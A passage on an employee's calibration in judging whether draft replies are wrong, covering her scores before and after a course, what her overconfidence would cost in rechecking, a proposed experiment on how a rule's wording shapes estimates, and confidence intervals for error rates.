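The outcome is 1 for a wrong draft and 0 for a correct one, and lower scores are better. She scores 0.106 before the course and 0.129 after it, while C scores 0.160.

Her overconfidence would matter if the shop used her estimates. Suppose a colleague rechecks every draft that she thinks has at least a 10% chance of being wrong, and catches every error in those drafts. Before the course, the colleague would recheck 40 drafts and find 17 errors. Afterwards, the colleague would recheck 20 and find 13. Four more wrong replies would get through after the course, even though she flagged errors as well as before.

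The wording of a rule might cause or prevent this. In the earlier illustration, 12 of 25 drafts about foreign orders were wrong. "About half of these drafts are wrong" gives the employee a sensible estimate, but "these drafts are often wrong" leaves her to guess the rate, and a single draft about Norway doesn't include one. An experiment could give people the rule with the rate, the rule without it, or examples, and ask them to estimate how likely each draft is to be wrong before anyone learns the right answers.

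Estimating how often drafts judged "safe" are wrong would take many reviewers. If one employee judges 60 drafts safe and three are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 1% to 14%. With 50 reviewers who each had that result on different drafts, the interval would narrow to about 4% to 6%.
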